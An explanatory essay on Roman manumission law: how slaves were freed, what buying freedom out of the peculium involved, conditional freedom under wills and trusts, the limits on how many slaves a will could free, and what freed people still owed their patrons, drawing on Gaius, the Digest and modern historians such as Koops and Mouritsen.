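# Roman manumission and the freedman's continuing duties to a former master

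## What did freeing a slave change in Roman law?

Manumission was the act by which a Roman owner freed a slave. A slave freed in the right form also became a Roman citizen. The former owner became the patron (*patronus* or *patrona*) of the freed man or woman (*libertus* or *liberta*), with continuing legal claims to respect, to labor that the freed person had promised, and often to part of the freed person's estate. Owners were freeing slaves by the time of Rome's first written laws in the fifth century BC and were still doing so under the emperor Justinian in the sixth century AD. The rules take up a good deal of the surviving legal writing. Stagl, in *Favor libertatis* (2023), estimates that about a quarter of the fragments in the Digest, Justinian's collection of extracts from earlier jurists, touch on slavery.

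### The slave before freedom

Gaius, a jurist who wrote a textbook of Roman law in the second half of the second century AD, divides all people into free and slave, and then divides the free into freeborn and freed. An owner held a slave under *dominium*, the same full legal ownership that applied to a field or an ox. A slave could not own property, marry lawfully or sue. In Poste's translation, *Gai Institutiones* (1904), Gaius writes that "the owner acquires everything acquired by the slave." By his day the emperor Antoninus Pius had set some limits on cruelty. An owner who killed his own slave without cause was as liable as if he had killed someone else's, and an owner guilty of intolerable cruelty had to sell the slave, who remained a slave under the new owner.

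Many slaves nevertheless ran shops, kept accounts and lent money. The *peculium* allowed this. It was a fund that legally belonged to the master but that the slave managed as his own. The jurist Tubero, translated in Scott's (1932) *The Digest or Pandects, Book XV*, defined it as what a slave keeps apart from the master's accounts with the master's permission, less anything the slave owes the master. It could include land, goods, debts due from other people, and other slaves with funds of their own, but not anything the slave had stolen from the master. The master could enlarge the fund, shrink it or take it back.

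A slave could not be sued, so outsiders needed some assurance before dealing with one. The praetor, the magistrate whose yearly edict stated which claims the courts would hear, let them sue the master up to the value of the peculium. If a slave's peculium was worth 100 and he owed his master 30, a merchant who had sold to him on credit could recover at most 70, because the master's claim was deducted first. The edict also gave outsiders separate claims against the master if he had profited from the deal or ordered it. With these rules in place, a slave could do business on some scale. Another extract in Scott's translation includes slaves among those who might run a ship and collect its receipts.

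### Three formal methods

According to Gaius, for a freed slave to become a citizen, the slave had to be at least thirty, and the owner had to hold full title under Roman civil law and free the slave by the rod, the census or a will. López Barja, Masi Doria and Roth (2023) explain in *Junian Latinity in the Roman Empire* that modern historians call these three methods "formal" because the state took part in each.

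Freeing by the rod (*vindicta*) was a lawsuit that the owner lost on purpose. *Formal Manumission* (2020) gives the steps, though it is a blog digest and so a weak authority for the detail. The owner, the slave and a third person went before a magistrate. The third person laid a rod on the slave and declared him free. The owner also touched the slave with the rod, admitted the claim, turned the slave around three times and let him go. The magistrate's acceptance made the result binding.

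Later the ceremony was dropped and the owner's declaration was enough. In an extract in Scott's (1932) *The Digest or Pandects, Book XL*, Gaius notes that magistrates often freed slaves on the way to the baths or the games. The third-century jurist Ulpian recalls a case at a country house where the praetor had no lictor, his official attendant, with him. The jurist Julian freed some of his own slaves while he was the presiding magistrate, acting as both owner and magistrate, and advised colleagues to do the same. An emperor could free a slave without the rod by stating his will.

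In manumission by census, a slave became free by enrolling in the list of citizens with his owner's consent. This was possible only occasionally, because censuses were held no more than once every five years.

An owner could free a slave by will with just a clause such as *Stichus servus meus liber esto*, "let my slave Stichus be free." The owner kept the slave's services for life, and the heirs bore the loss. If the will failed, the slave normally stayed a slave. Under Augustus, the lex Fufia Caninia of 2 BC limited how many slaves an owner could free by will. An owner of three to ten slaves could free half of them, an owner of eleven to thirty a third, and so on down to a fifth, with a maximum of one hundred. Some testators wrote the names in a circle so that nobody could tell which ones came after the limit, but in that case none of the slaves were freed. The limit did not apply to other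 methods, and Gaius points out that a living owner could still free a whole household by the rod.

### What the freed person gained

Most obviously, manumission released a slave from the owner's power. Justinian's textbook, in Moyle's translation (*The Institutes of Justinian* (1913)), derives the word from *manus*, "hand," an old name for that power. The freed person owned anything he or she earned from then on. If the owner freed the slave while alive and did not mention the peculium, the slave's fund, the freed person kept it. If the owner freed the slave by will, the peculium stayed with the estate unless the will granted it to the freed person. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, doubts that this default mattered much in practice, since slaves often paid for their freedom out of the peculium and so had reason to bargain over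 it.

A freedman who became a citizen normally took his patron's first and family names and kept his slave name as a third, so Cicero's secretary Tiro became Marcus Tullius Tiro. Citizenship also allowed him to marry lawfully. If he married a citizen, their children were freeborn and he had a father's legal power over them. Children born while their mother was a slave were slaves, and freeing her later did not free them. The jurists softened this rule by treating a child as freeborn if the mother had been free at any moment between conception and birth.

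A freed person was still not the equal of a freeborn citizen. Stagl describes limited political and civic rights, and in Scott's translation of the Digest, even a freedman's home town for purposes of local law was that of his patron. The patron also had private claims on the freed person. *Obsequium* was a duty of respect and loyalty, much of which consisted of restrictions on taking the patron to court. *Operae* were days of work, owed only if the freed person had sworn or promised them. When the freed person died, the patron might have a claim on the estate. The patron had duties in return, and could lose these rights by neglecting those duties.

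### The age limits of AD 4

The lex Aelia Sentia, another of Augustus's laws, set a minimum age of thirty for the slave and twenty for the owner. Jurists held that an owner born on 1 January could free a slave from midnight at the start of his twentieth birthday, because the twentieth year counted as complete once its last day had started. A boy of fourteen could make a will, but he could not free anyone in it until he was twenty.

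Both limits gave way if the owner showed good cause before a council and then used the rod. At Rome five senators and five knights (members of the wealthy order just below the senate) sat on the council, and in the provinces twenty Roman citizens did. Gaius lists the usual causes for freeing a slave under thirty:

- the slave was the owner's own child, brother or sister, or a foster child
- the slave taught the owner's children
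- the owner wanted the man as a business agent
- the owner wanted to marry the woman

An owner under twenty could also free a parent, a teacher or a foster-brother. Later jurists accepted past services as grounds, such as defending the master against robbers, nursing him through an illness or warning him of a plot. To prevent abuse, they required a slave freed to act as an agent to be at least eighteen, and a man who freed a woman to marry her had to swear to do so within six months.

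Without the council's approval, a slave under thirty gained only a lesser freedom without citizenship, the same status that informally freed slaves held. An owner under twenty could not grant even that without approval. The statute also cancelled manumissions meant to cheat creditors. A slave whom an owner had chained or branded as a punishment could be freed, but could never become a citizen or live within a hundred miles of Rome.

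### Why the legal texts need care

Most of this law survives through Justinian, whose lawyers cut the writings of the earlier jurists from more than three million lines to about 150,000 and published the result, the Digest, in 533. In his order of 530 (*The Digest, First Preface*, trans. Scott 1932), Justinian told them to remove what was superfluous, supply what was missing, and correct faulty wording so that it would seem to have been "written in this way in the first place." In the decree confirming the work (*The Digest, Second Preface*, trans. Scott 1932), he acknowledged many important changes and forbade anyone to compare the new text with the old. A passage under Ulpian's name may therefore give the law of about AD 210, that of 533, or a mixture of the two.

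Gaius is the best check on Justinian's compilation because his textbook also survives outside it. Abdy and Walker, in *The Commentaries of Gaius and Rules of Ulpian* (1876), record that the historian Niebuhr found the manuscript in 1816. Gaius wrote that slaves *over thirty* could gain freedom at any time, even while the magistrate was passing by. Justinian's textbook keeps the passing magistrate but drops the words about age. Justinian had abolished the age rule for slaves in 530, and without Gaius nobody could tell from the later sentence that it had once included an age limit.

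The comparison can also remove doubts about a text. Stagl points to Gaius's own manuscript for the principle of deciding doubtful cases in favor of freedom, which some scholars thought Justinian's lawyers had invented. Texts on patrons and freedmen call for particular caution, because Justinian rewrote that branch of the law in 531, just before the Digest appeared, and his lawyers had good reason to alter the old extracts to match.

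### The tax, and how many slaves became free

The state taxed manumission at 5 percent of the slave's market value. Livy dates the tax to 357 BC. Two documents from Egypt mention it. In a will of AD 142, the cavalryman Antonius Silvanus directed that his estate should pay the tax on his slave Cronion. A certificate for Antonius Hermes, aged forty, records a payment of 20 denarii, which implies a value of at least 400. Total receipts would be the ideal measure of how often Romans freed their slaves, but Koops warns that the surviving evidence about the tax yields no reliable figures.

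Few historians doubt that the Romans freed many slaves. Mouritsen, in *The Freedman in the Roman World*, calls manumission "remarkably common." About three-quarters of the epitaphs in the city of Rome concern former slaves, but their share of the population must have been smaller, because freed people were unusually keen on inscriptions and most poor people, slave or free, left none.

In 1972 the historian Géza Alföldy studied the ages at death in more than 1,800 funerary inscriptions. López Barja (2007), in *Razones*, reports that of the 1,201 freed people with a stated age, 750 had died before thirty, and so had been freed before then. The inscriptions show that early freedom was common among the freed people they commemorate, but they don't support Alföldy's conclusion that slaves could normally expect freedom at around thirty. They leave out everyone who died a slave without a tombstone,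 and families may have been more likely to record an age when the death was early.

The census returns from Roman Egypt are a less selective sample, but they record only 118 slaves over three centuries, and historians disagree about what they show. Koops takes them to mean that owners generally freed men between thirty and forty, and women only after their childbearing years. López Barja finds a majority of women and a majority under thirty, though both historians cite the same pages of the same modern study.

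The disagreement about women matters because a freedwoman's later children were free. If owners had freed most young women, the slave population would have shrunk unless births and new captives made up the loss. Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient populations, therefore thinks owners could not have freed women of childbearing age at high rates. López Barja replies that the slave population of the United States grew by births alone, and that women made up around 60 percent of freed slaves in the Spanish American cities with usable records.

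Scheidel's model assumes that owners freed 10 to 20 percent of the remaining slaves in each five-year age group, starting at twenty-five. Among those who lived to fifty, six rounds of this would have freed about 47 percent at the lower rate (1 − 0.9⁶) and 74 percent at the higher. Koops remarks that historians have mostly accepted the model without comment, for lack of a better guess. López Barja calls it gratuitous and thinks it too high, since Buenos Aires freed only between 0.4 and 1.3 percent of its slaves a year around 1800. The comparison is rough because the Buenos Aires rate includes children and Scheidel's does not. Scheidel (1997) judged the overall incidence of manumission "rather low," which is compatible with his model if many slaves died before twenty-five.

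A slave's chance of being freed depended heavily on where he or she lived. Mouritsen (2008) argued in *Quantifying Roman manumission using epigraphic evidence* that the household tombs of two great families, the Statilii and the Volusii, suggest a very high rate of manumission among the staff of the rich. Farm slaves and miners hardly appear in the record. López Barja thinks most slaves were rural and had little hope of release, whereas Scheidel later estimated that Italy had 500,000 to 1,000,000 slaves in the towns and 250,000 to 750,000 in the country. A skilled or trusted slave in a city probably had a real prospect of freedom by middle age. Every estimate of the rate for the whole slave population rests on assumption alone.

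## Could slaves buy their freedom, and did they then owe less?

Many Roman slaves bought their freedom, usually out of the peculium. Those who paid no longer owed their patron days of labor, but they normally still owed respect, and the patron kept a claim on the freed person's estate. Only a purchase through a cooperative third party removed nearly all of the patron's rights.

### Paying with money the master already owned

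A slave who paid from the peculium was giving the master money the master could have taken without freeing anyone. Jurists often dealt with this by looking at how the master had recorded the payment. An extract in Scott's (1932) *The Digest or Pandects* gives a case from Alfenus, a jurist of the first century BC. A slave had paid his master an agreed sum for his freedom, but the master died before freeing him. The master's will gave the slave his freedom and his peculium, and the slave wanted the money back. Alfenus answered that the heirs could keep the money if the master had entered it in his own accounts, because it had then left the peculium. If the master had set it aside as the slave's payment, it was still part of the peculium and the heirs had to return it.

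Ulpian addressed the problem more directly when discussing slaves who got someone else to buy them. He wrote that, strictly speaking, nobody can buy a slave with the slave's own money, because a slave cannot have any. But one should believe "with closed eyes," in Koops's translation, that this had happened, as long as the buyer had not used his own money. The price could come from the peculium, a windfall, a friend's gift or a loan. A court only had to find out whether the buyer had spent any of his own money, not who had owned the money he used.

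### Which bargains a slave could enforce

A bare agreement between master and slave gave the slave no claim in court. In AD 294 the emperor Diocletian ruled that a mistress who had promised freedom after a fixed period of service did not have to keep her word. In another case that year, the master had already taken the slave's money, but Diocletian only wanted the provincial governor to urge the master to keep his promise.

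Masters did feel some pressure from custom and fear to free slaves. An epitaph from Smyrna commemorates Ericthonius, who died at twenty-eight, "when he ought to be manumitted at age 30." The wording suggests either an agreement or a general expectation. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the city prefect of Rome. Tacitus says that either Pedanius had refused to free the slave after agreeing on a price, or the two were rivals over a lover.

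A slave was safer if he gave the money to a third party, who bought him from the master and then freed him. The danger was that the buyer would keep him. Between 161 and 169 Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus ruled in a rescript that a slave bought with his own money could demand his freedom. Although slaves normally could not sue, he could take the buyer before the urban prefect at Rome or the governor in a province. But in Scott's translation, a slave who failed to prove his case went to the mines unless the master preferred to have him back.

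The slave and the buyer had to agree at the start. The rescript applied if the buyer advanced the money under such an agreement and the slave repaid him. Ulpian extended it to a slave who had paid only part of the price and worked off the rest. But if a stranger bought a slave in the ordinary way, the slave gained no claim by later offering him the price.

In the third arrangement, an owner sold a slave on condition that the buyer free him, either at once or after a set time. Under a constitution of Marcus Aurelius and his son Commodus, from about 178, the slave became free automatically if the buyer did not comply. One seller required the buyer to free a woman after a year; otherwise the seller could seize her or claim ten gold pieces. When the buyer broke the agreement, the jurist Papinian held that she was free anyway and that nobody could claim the money. In another case, a man bought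 a woman named Pamphila on the same one-year term, and a court then found that he was himself a slave. She passed to his master with the condition still attached. Terms could be long. The emperor Alexander Severus ruled on a girl called Firmia, who was sold at seven and due for release at twenty-five.

All these arrangements needed an owner who was willing to sell. Koops describes two ways around this that did not work:

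- A slave could ask someone to buy him, but Ulpian held that the request did not oblige the owner to sell.
- A slave could have a friend bring a sham lawsuit over his status. Roman courts normally gave judgment in money, so a master who won might have had to accept a payment and let the slave go. Papinian closed this route by ruling that a victorious master could insist on taking the slave himself.

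An owner lost the right to refuse sooner if an outsider paid. Papinian held that an owner who had accepted money from another person to free his slave could be forced to do it, and added that the money was often the slave's own. A slave was therefore better off paying through a brother or a friend than paying his master directly. A master could also set the price in his will, which bound his heirs.

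### What freedom cost

Prices in the Digest are useless as evidence because the jurists nearly always use 10 as an example price for a slave. Papyri from Egypt are better evidence. A seventeen-year-old's freedom cost 1,000 drachmae (250 denarii) in AD 101, and a thirty-four-year-old woman named Helena gained hers for 2,200 drachmae in 221. For comparison, a man of thirty-two was sold for 900 drachmae in 91 or 92. Koops concludes that slaves paid close to the market price, perhaps with a premium, though the sample is far too small to measure one. Skilled slaves paid much more. One doctor's inscription records a payment of 50,000 sesterces (12,500 denarii).

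Diocletian's edict on maximum prices, issued in 301, allows a rough estimate of how long a slave might need to save. It capped the price of an unskilled male slave between sixteen and forty at 30,000 denarii and an unskilled day's wage at 20 to 25 denarii. At 250 working days a year, the price equals 4.8 to 6 years of wages. No source states what share of his earnings a slave could keep. If he kept and saved half, he would need about 10 to 12 years, so a man who started at eighteen could pay by about thirty. If he kept and saved a quarter, he would need 19 to 24 years and would be around forty.

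While the slave saved half his wages, the owner collected the other half, which added up to the full price of a slave, and then received the price as well. The edict set legal maximums after severe inflation, so the ratio of price to wages is more useful than the sums themselves. Cicero told the senate in the 40s BC that hard-working captives usually served less than six years. He was making a political point about Caesar's rule, but the remark would have been unconvincing if nobody gained freedom that quickly.

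### Why masters agreed to sell

In *Slavery and Freedom*, Dari-Mattiacci explains why a master would reward his slaves when he could beat them and keep everything they earned. The explanation rests on what the master could observe. In the model, the master cannot see how hard a slave works, only a sign of it, such as hours in the field or a shop's sales. The sign is right with probability *q*, so a *q* of 1 means perfect information and a *q* of ½ means the sign is worthless.

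Let *e* be what the effort costs the slave and *c* what a reward is worth to him. If he works, he gets the reward with probability *q*. If he shirks, he still gets it by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. He therefore works only if

*qc* − *e* ≥ (1 − *q*)*c*, which means *c* ≥ *e* / (2*q* − 1).

A punishment has to be as large as a reward to have the same effect. Either must be worth 1.25 times the effort when the sign is right 90 percent of the time, and five times the effort when it is right 60 percent of the time.

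The master's costs are different in the two cases. Once the incentive is large enough, the slave works. A master who uses rewards then has to pay with probability *q*, whereas one who uses threats punishes only by mistake, with probability 1 − *q*. If a unit of reward costs the master *k*₁ and a unit of punishment costs him *k*₂, he prefers rewards when

*k*₁ / *k*₂ ≤ (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If a master judges a slave's effort correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward is the better choice only if it costs him no more than a ninth as much as an equally strong punishment. If he is right 60 percent of the time, the reward can cost up to two-thirds as much. Field hands' hours were easy to check, so masters threatened them with punishment. An estate manager's decisions were harder to judge, because a bad harvest might not be his fault.

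The right-hand side is never more than 1, so however poor his information, the master in this model chooses rewards only if punishment would cost him at least as much as rewards would. That was likely when a beating would injure an expensively trained slave or interrupt a profitable business. The model therefore fits the skilled and trusted slaves who appear most often in the record of manumission. But it covers rewards of every kind, so it does not show that slaves usually paid for their freedom.

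It also assumes that the master hands over the reward he announced, though a bare agreement did not oblige him to. A slave who doubted his master's word had less reason to work, so bargains that a court would enforce could benefit both. Koops adds that freeing a slave cost the owner less than it seemed to, because he could use the slave's payment to buy a replacement and might later inherit from the freedman.

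### How much of manumission was a sale?

Koops gives a count of the Digest fragments that mention terms of manumission:

| Term | Fragments |
|---|---|
| Payment of a price | 190 |
| Days of labor after freedom | 101 |
| A fixed period of service or a fixed age | 87 |
| Rendering accounts | 66 |
| No condition | 45 |

If no fragment appears under two headings, only 9 percent of the total involve no condition. Koops argues that jurists would not have discussed payment at such length unless it was common. The count shows that they regarded payment as an ordinary event and had detailed rules for it, but not what share of slaves paid. As Koops acknowledges, lawyers had little to argue about when a master freed a slave for nothing. Justinian's editors also chose which discussions survived. Wills gave rise to more disputes than bargains between the living did, and they account for 119 of the 190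 fragments on price. The historian Keith Hopkins, who made a smaller count in 1978, called frequency of mention "a risky criterion."

Roth (2010), in *Peculium, freedom, citizenship*, tries to avoid counting and starts from the rule that a slave freed by a living master kept the peculium by default. In her view, the emperors could put the rule so simply because master and slave had normally agreed on a price beforehand, and the slave kept whatever was left after paying it. She adds that the three surviving documents of manumission "among friends," an informal declaration by the owner, all record a price. But these documents are papyri from Egypt and are weak evidence for Italy, and the rule on the peculium fits equally well with masters letting favored slaves keep their savings.

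Meyer (2011), in *Henrik Mouritsen*, a review of Mouritsen's book on freedmen, reports his view that self-purchase was "the exception, not the rule," and happened when neither side expected the relationship to continue. Mouritsen thinks a master more often freed a slave he knew and trusted, who went on working as his agent or manager, and that the peculium was a nest egg for that later life.

Koops objects that affection, loyal service and deathbed generosity cannot explain why owners freed so many men while they were still productive. He also finds it hard to see how manumission could be "both very common and very selective," as Mouritsen holds. But much of Koops's evidence for early release comes from epitaphs, which over-represent trusted household staff, the people Mouritsen's explanation fits best.

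The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. A master could accept payment from a slave's peculium for his freedom, let him keep the rest and go on employing him. Purchase was probably too familiar to have been rare, at least among skilled slaves in towns, but no evidence shows that most freed slaves had paid.

### What a slave who had paid still owed

From Hadrian's reign at the latest, a patron who had accepted money for a slave's freedom could not impose operae, the promised days of labor. Koops compares operae to a loan in which the master advanced the price of freedom and the freedman worked it off afterward. On that view, a patron who took both money and labor would have recovered the price twice.

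The same limit applied to an owner who was compelled to free a slave. Ulpian held that if a slave became free under Marcus Aurelius's rule on conditional sales, any operae (labor services) the buyer had imposed were void. In discussing a related case, he explained that such people do not become freedmen in the same way as those whom an owner frees voluntarily. Hadrian had already ruled out operae for slaves freed under a trust, a request in a will that the heir was legally bound to carry out. But according to the jurist Valens, someone freed under a trust who promised labor, knowing that he could refuse, had made a gift of it and could be sued for it.

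Other rights were more durable. The table follows Koops; "probably" marks entries that he infers without a direct source.

| How the slave became free | Labor | Estate if there is no will | Share of the estate despite a will | Support for a patron in need | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freed by a living owner for nothing | If promised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid the owner under an agreement | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
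| Sold on condition of release | No | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Freed under a trust in a will | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Bought by a third party with the slave's own money | No | No | No | No | No |

Most slaves who paid for their freedom therefore owed their patron, the former master, less labor. He kept his claim on the freedman's estate, which could be worth more than the labor, although the texts conflict about part of that claim. The surviving text of the Digest denies a patron who took money the right to override the freedman's will. A rescript of AD 210 grants that right, and scholars generally correct the Digest to agree with the rescript.

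The third-party buyer lost almost all of a patron's rights because he had only lent his name to the purchase and had given up nothing of his own. Some of the evidence for this is late. Koops cites only Justinian's law of 531 for the rule that the buyer could not inherit when the freedman left no will.

The original owner's reason for agreeing to such a sale is less obvious, since he gave up a future claim on the freedman's estate that he could have kept by freeing the slave himself. Mouritsen treats the arrangement as an anomaly. Koops infers that some slaves controlled enough hidden money to insist on it, since the owner could get that money only by accepting their terms. The arrangement also fits Mouritsen's broader view of self-purchase, because an owner who expected no further dealings with a slave had less reason to keep a patron's rights.

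## What was the position of a slave freed by will on a condition?

If a master wrote the price of a slave's freedom or a term of service into his will, the slave could still gain his freedom after the master died. Roman lawyers called such a slave a *statuliber*. He remained a slave until he met the condition, and the heir could put him to work or sell him in the meantime. He then became free, no matter who owned him. Koops notes that such slaves already appear in the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws.

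In Scott's translation, the jurist Paul defines a statuliber as someone who "will be entitled to his freedom" at a set time or on meeting a condition. The Latin, which Milazzo (2014) prints in *Statuliber ex die*, is stronger because the slave already "has" his freedom, fixed for a time or on a condition. Most modern scholars, according to Milazzo, tie the status to uncertainty about whether a condition will be met, but Paul's wording also covers a slave who only had to wait for a date.

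### A slave with a claim to freedom

The jurist Pomponius thought these slaves hardly differed from any others. In a criminal trial they faced the same penalties. If one of them caused damage, the heir could hand him over to the victim as compensation. If a woman had a child before she met her condition, the child was the heir's slave.

The heir was also entitled to the slave's work. Alfenus considered a slave who was to be free on paying the heir ten gold pieces and had been handing over his wages. When the wages came to more than ten, the slave claimed he was free. Alfenus disagreed, because the slave had paid the money on account of his labor and not for his freedom. According to Ulpian, an heir could stop a slave from earning the money, since the slave had to work for his master. But if the heir confiscated what the slave had already earned, the slave became free.

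A sale did not change the condition for a slave's freedom. If he had to pay ten and had given the heir five, he owed the other five to the buyer. The same was true if the new owner had received him as a legacy, won him in court or acquired him by long possession. An heir who knowingly hid the condition from a buyer committed fraud. The jurist Modestinus ruled out harsh terms of sale, such as a ban on ever freeing the slave.

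This protection began only when an heir accepted the estate. The master could rewrite his will at any time before he died. Heirs might also be tempted to hide a will that freed valuable slaves, and Koops cites a rescript of Marcus Aurelius and Commodus that let a slave sue them for doing so.

### Paying and serving

A slave freed on condition of paying a sum could pay it out of his peculium. Money stolen from the heir did not count, because Ulpian regarded the slave as returning it rather than giving it, but a slave who took silver plate, sold it and paid with the proceeds did become free. Neratius added that a slave who had ten gold pieces but owed his master ten could not use them, because the debt left him with no peculium. A slave could also pay early. If he had to pay ten a year for three years, he could offer all thirty at once, which gave him his freedom sooner and the heir his money.

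Other slaves had to serve for a period, and Koops finds terms in the Digest from one year to fifteen. Paul took a year to mean 365 consecutive days. Sick days counted if the slave was willing to work, but days spent as a runaway did not. Alfenus held that a slave who had to serve seven years and ran away for one of them owed another year. If the term was longer than the slave could possibly live, the grant of freedom was void, because the master had never meant to free him.

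The length of service could depend on the date from which the term was counted. One testator wanted his accountant December, his steward Severus and Severus's wife Victorina to be free "in eight years" and to serve his son until then. He died two and a half years after making the will. The jurist Scaevola counted from the date of the will unless someone could prove that the testator intended otherwise, so the three had five and a half years left to serve instead of eight.

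### When the heir got in the way

The heir often stood to gain if the slave failed to meet the condition, because he would keep the slave. Roman law therefore treated a condition as met if someone who would profit from its failure kept it from being met. If a slave had to pay the heir ten gold pieces and the heir refused them, the slave was free without paying. If a slave had to serve the heir and the heir sold him, he was free at once. Julian applied the rule to a woman called Arethusa, who was to be free if she bore three children. If the heir gave her a drug to prevent her from conceiving, she became free immediately.

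Paul held that if a will freed a slave on condition of travelling to Capua and the heir forbade the journey, the slave became free only after the time the journey would have taken.

For slaves, the jurists went beyond the general rule. Ulpian thought it enough that the slave was not at fault for the unmet condition, so obstruction by a guardian or agent had the same effect as obstruction by the heir. Julian held that a slave could still become free if the person he was to pay had died, though he could not claim a legacy that depended on the same payment. But a master could make freedom depend on someone else's choice. If Stichus was to be free "if Titius should ascend to the Capitol," and Titius refused, Stichus stayed a slave.

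### Why rendering accounts meant paying the balance

Masters often required slaves who handled money to render their accounts before becoming free. The jurist Africanus, in Koops's translation, explained that this "means no more than to pay the balance." Accurate books were of little use to the heir if the money was missing. A slave who had collected 900 in rent and spent 650 on repairs, for example, owed the estate 250. If he had only 200 left, he could add 50 from his peculium. Koops observes that the jurists regarded such muddles as normal and did not mind where the slave found the missing money.

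The duty was broader than Africanus's phrase suggests. The jurist Callistratus also required the slave to hand over the books, and Modestinus wanted an account of business that the slave had never written down. Scaevola, asked about property that slaves had taken by fraud, replied that the condition covered everything concerning their management and honesty. But a slave banker did not have to cover the debts of borrowers who could not pay. If part of the balance was unclear, Neratius and Aristo let the slave give security for it, since otherwise many slaves would never have become free.

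This condition may have been the only way for the master's heirs to get an account. Archelaus was heir to his father, a former slave whose master had freed him unconditionally by will. In a rescript reproduced in Exilian's *The Roman Law*, the emperors told Archelaus that nobody could make him account for business his father had done as a slave.

### Calenus the accountant

Labeo, a jurist of Augustus's time, discussed a will that freed the testator's accountant, Calenus, if he appeared to have kept the accounts carefully. Calenus was also to have "all his goods" and a legacy of a hundred. Pomponius, who reported the case, explained that the care had to benefit the master, not the slave, and that Calenus had to pay over the balance in good faith. The heirs decided whether he had met the condition, but they had to judge as a reliable citizen would and could not simply refuse.

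Pomponius had reason to insist on good faith, because Calenus held his own money as well as his master's and was going to keep his own. He would therefore gain whatever he left out of the balance.

The clause gave him a strong reason to be honest all the same. Suppose that he held 1,000, of which 600 was his master's. If he paid over the 600, he would leave with his freedom, his own 400 and the legacy of 100. If he passed off another 200 as his own and nobody noticed, he would leave with his freedom and 700. Suppose also that he valued freedom at 1,000 and would lose everything if the heirs caught him. Honesty was then worth 1,500 to him, and cheating was worth 1,700 or nothing. With *p* as the chance of detection, cheating paid only if

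1,700 × (1 − *p*) > 1,500, which means *p* < about 12 percent.

Koops accepts that some slaves took the gamble. The threat may also have been weaker than this example assumes. According to the rescript to Archelaus, a slave could not become free *before* he had returned what he had dishonestly taken, which implies he could still become free afterward.

### Cronion and the cavalryman's will

The cavalryman Antonius Silvanus made his will at Alexandria on 27 March 142. It survives on five wooden tablets, and Liebs (2000), in *Das Testament des Antonius Silvanus*, calls it the only Roman will to survive almost complete. Silvanus left everything to his underage son. A fellow soldier, Hierax, was to collect the property in the camp and give it to the boy's mother, Antonia Thermutha, to keep until the boy grew up.

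In his will, Silvanus wanted his slave Cronion to be free after his death "if he has handled everything properly and handed it over" to the heir or to Hierax (*si omnia recte tractauerit et tradiderit*; *Testamentum Antonii Silvani Equitis*, 1943). The historian Thomas Wiedemann took this as a reward for faithful service. Koops thinks Cronion looked after property or money for Silvanus and had to account for it and hand it over before he could go free.

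The family's situation supports Koops's reading. Liebs infers that Thermutha and her son lived outside the camp, so they may have known little about what Silvanus kept there or who owed him money. Cronion could help them find out, and his freedom depended on doing so. But the clause does not mention accounts, so Koops has to rely on the jurists' discussions of similar wills.

Cronion's terms were worse than those of Calenus. Silvanus left him no legacy and did not grant him his peculium, so anything left in it after the handover belonged to the estate. Cronion may also have waited a long time. The tablets probably come from Philadelphia, a settlement of veterans about 230 kilometers to the south, and Liebs suggests that Silvanus retired there.

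### Freedom left by trust

A master could also leave freedom by a trust, asking the heir or another beneficiary of the will to free a slave. The slave could belong to the master, the person asked or an outsider. An heir asked to free his own slave had to do so if he gained anything from the estate after its debts were paid. He had to buy and free an outsider's slave only if what he received would cover the price, and the outsider could refuse to sell.

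A slave whose freedom depended on a trust remained a slave until the person responsible freed him. He could take that person to court, but Ulpian acknowledged that many slaves claimed late or never. Some did not know their rights, and others feared a powerful heir. An heir could also delay the slave's freedom by staying away from court.

The senate dealt with this under Trajan, in about 103, by a decree named the *senatus consultum Rubrianum* after the consul Rubrius Gallus. The praetor summoned the heir by notice, edict or letter. If the heir did not appear, the praetor investigated whether the heir owed the slave freedom. If the heir did, the praetor declared so, and the slave had the same standing as if the dead master had freed him directly. Silla describes this as a fictitious manumission brought about by a court procedure.

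An heir who stayed away from court without a good reason lost both the slave and the rights of a patron, because the dead master became the freedman's patron. If the heir had a good reason for his absence, the slave still became free, but the heir remained the patron. Antoninus Pius later extended the penalty to heirs who came to court but refused to free the slave.

If a woman had a child after her freedom was due, the child was born free even if her manumission had been delayed. The jurist Marcian wrote that "freedom is not a private but a public matter," so whoever owed it should offer it without waiting for a claim. The rule did not apply to a woman who had yet to meet a condition in the will, because the master himself had chosen to make her wait.

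### Why these freedmen owed little labor

A slave freed directly by will became an *orcinus*, the freedman of a dead master. He owed no operae, because his patron was dead and the heir had neither decided to free him nor given up anything to do so. The heir had even profited if the slave had met a condition by paying or working. Some masters tried to secure labor for their heirs by freeing a slave "if he swears to give his services." Marcellus held that such a slave became free by swearing, even if the oath created no binding obligation.

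A slave freed under a trust had a living patron, normally the heir who carried out the master's request. Hadrian ruled in a rescript, reported by Ulpian (D. 38.1.7.4), that this patron could not demand operae (labour services), because he was doing what the dead man had asked and had accepted property on those terms. If the heir sold the slave instead of freeing him, the slave could insist on being freed by the heir rather than the buyer, to avoid having a harsher patron.

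Koops thinks that an orcinus also had no duty to support the patron's family if they fell into need. He infers this from the position of people whom the praetor declared free under the decree of 103. They had no such duty, and an orcinus, who had the same standing, can hardly have been worse off than they were. The evidence is hard to interpret because Justinian changed the rules in 531 and allowed a patron's son to impose labor. The patron's family kept its claim on the freedman's estate throughout.

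### How many slaves a will could free

The lex Fufia Caninia limited all this generosity, on a scale that Gaius gives in full in Poste's translation:

| Slaves owned | Most that a will could free |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | All |
| 3 to 10 | Half |
| 11 to 30 | A third |
| 31 to 100 | A quarter |
| 101 to 500 | A fifth |
| More than 500 | 100 slaves |

An owner of 80 slaves could free 20 by will and had to leave the other 60 to his heirs. An owner of 600 could free 100, or one in six. Taken literally, the statute's scale would have let an owner of ten free five but an owner of twelve only four. Gaius explains that the statute prevented this by never allowing an owner of more slaves to free fewer than an owner of less could, so the owner of twelve could also free five.

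The limit mattered most in large households. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian in Augustus's Rome, claimed to have seen owners free large numbers of slaves to fill out their funeral processions. The statute would not have stopped Silvanus from freeing Cronion if he had no more than one other slave. Justinian later repealed the statute.

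## What did informally freed slaves gain, and what did they lack?

An owner could also free a slave by saying so among friends or by writing the slave a letter, without a magistrate, a census or a will. Under the early emperors, a slave freed this way gained legal freedom and could own property, but did not become a Roman citizen. Lawyers called such a person a Junian Latin. He could not make a will, and when he died his patron took everything he owned.

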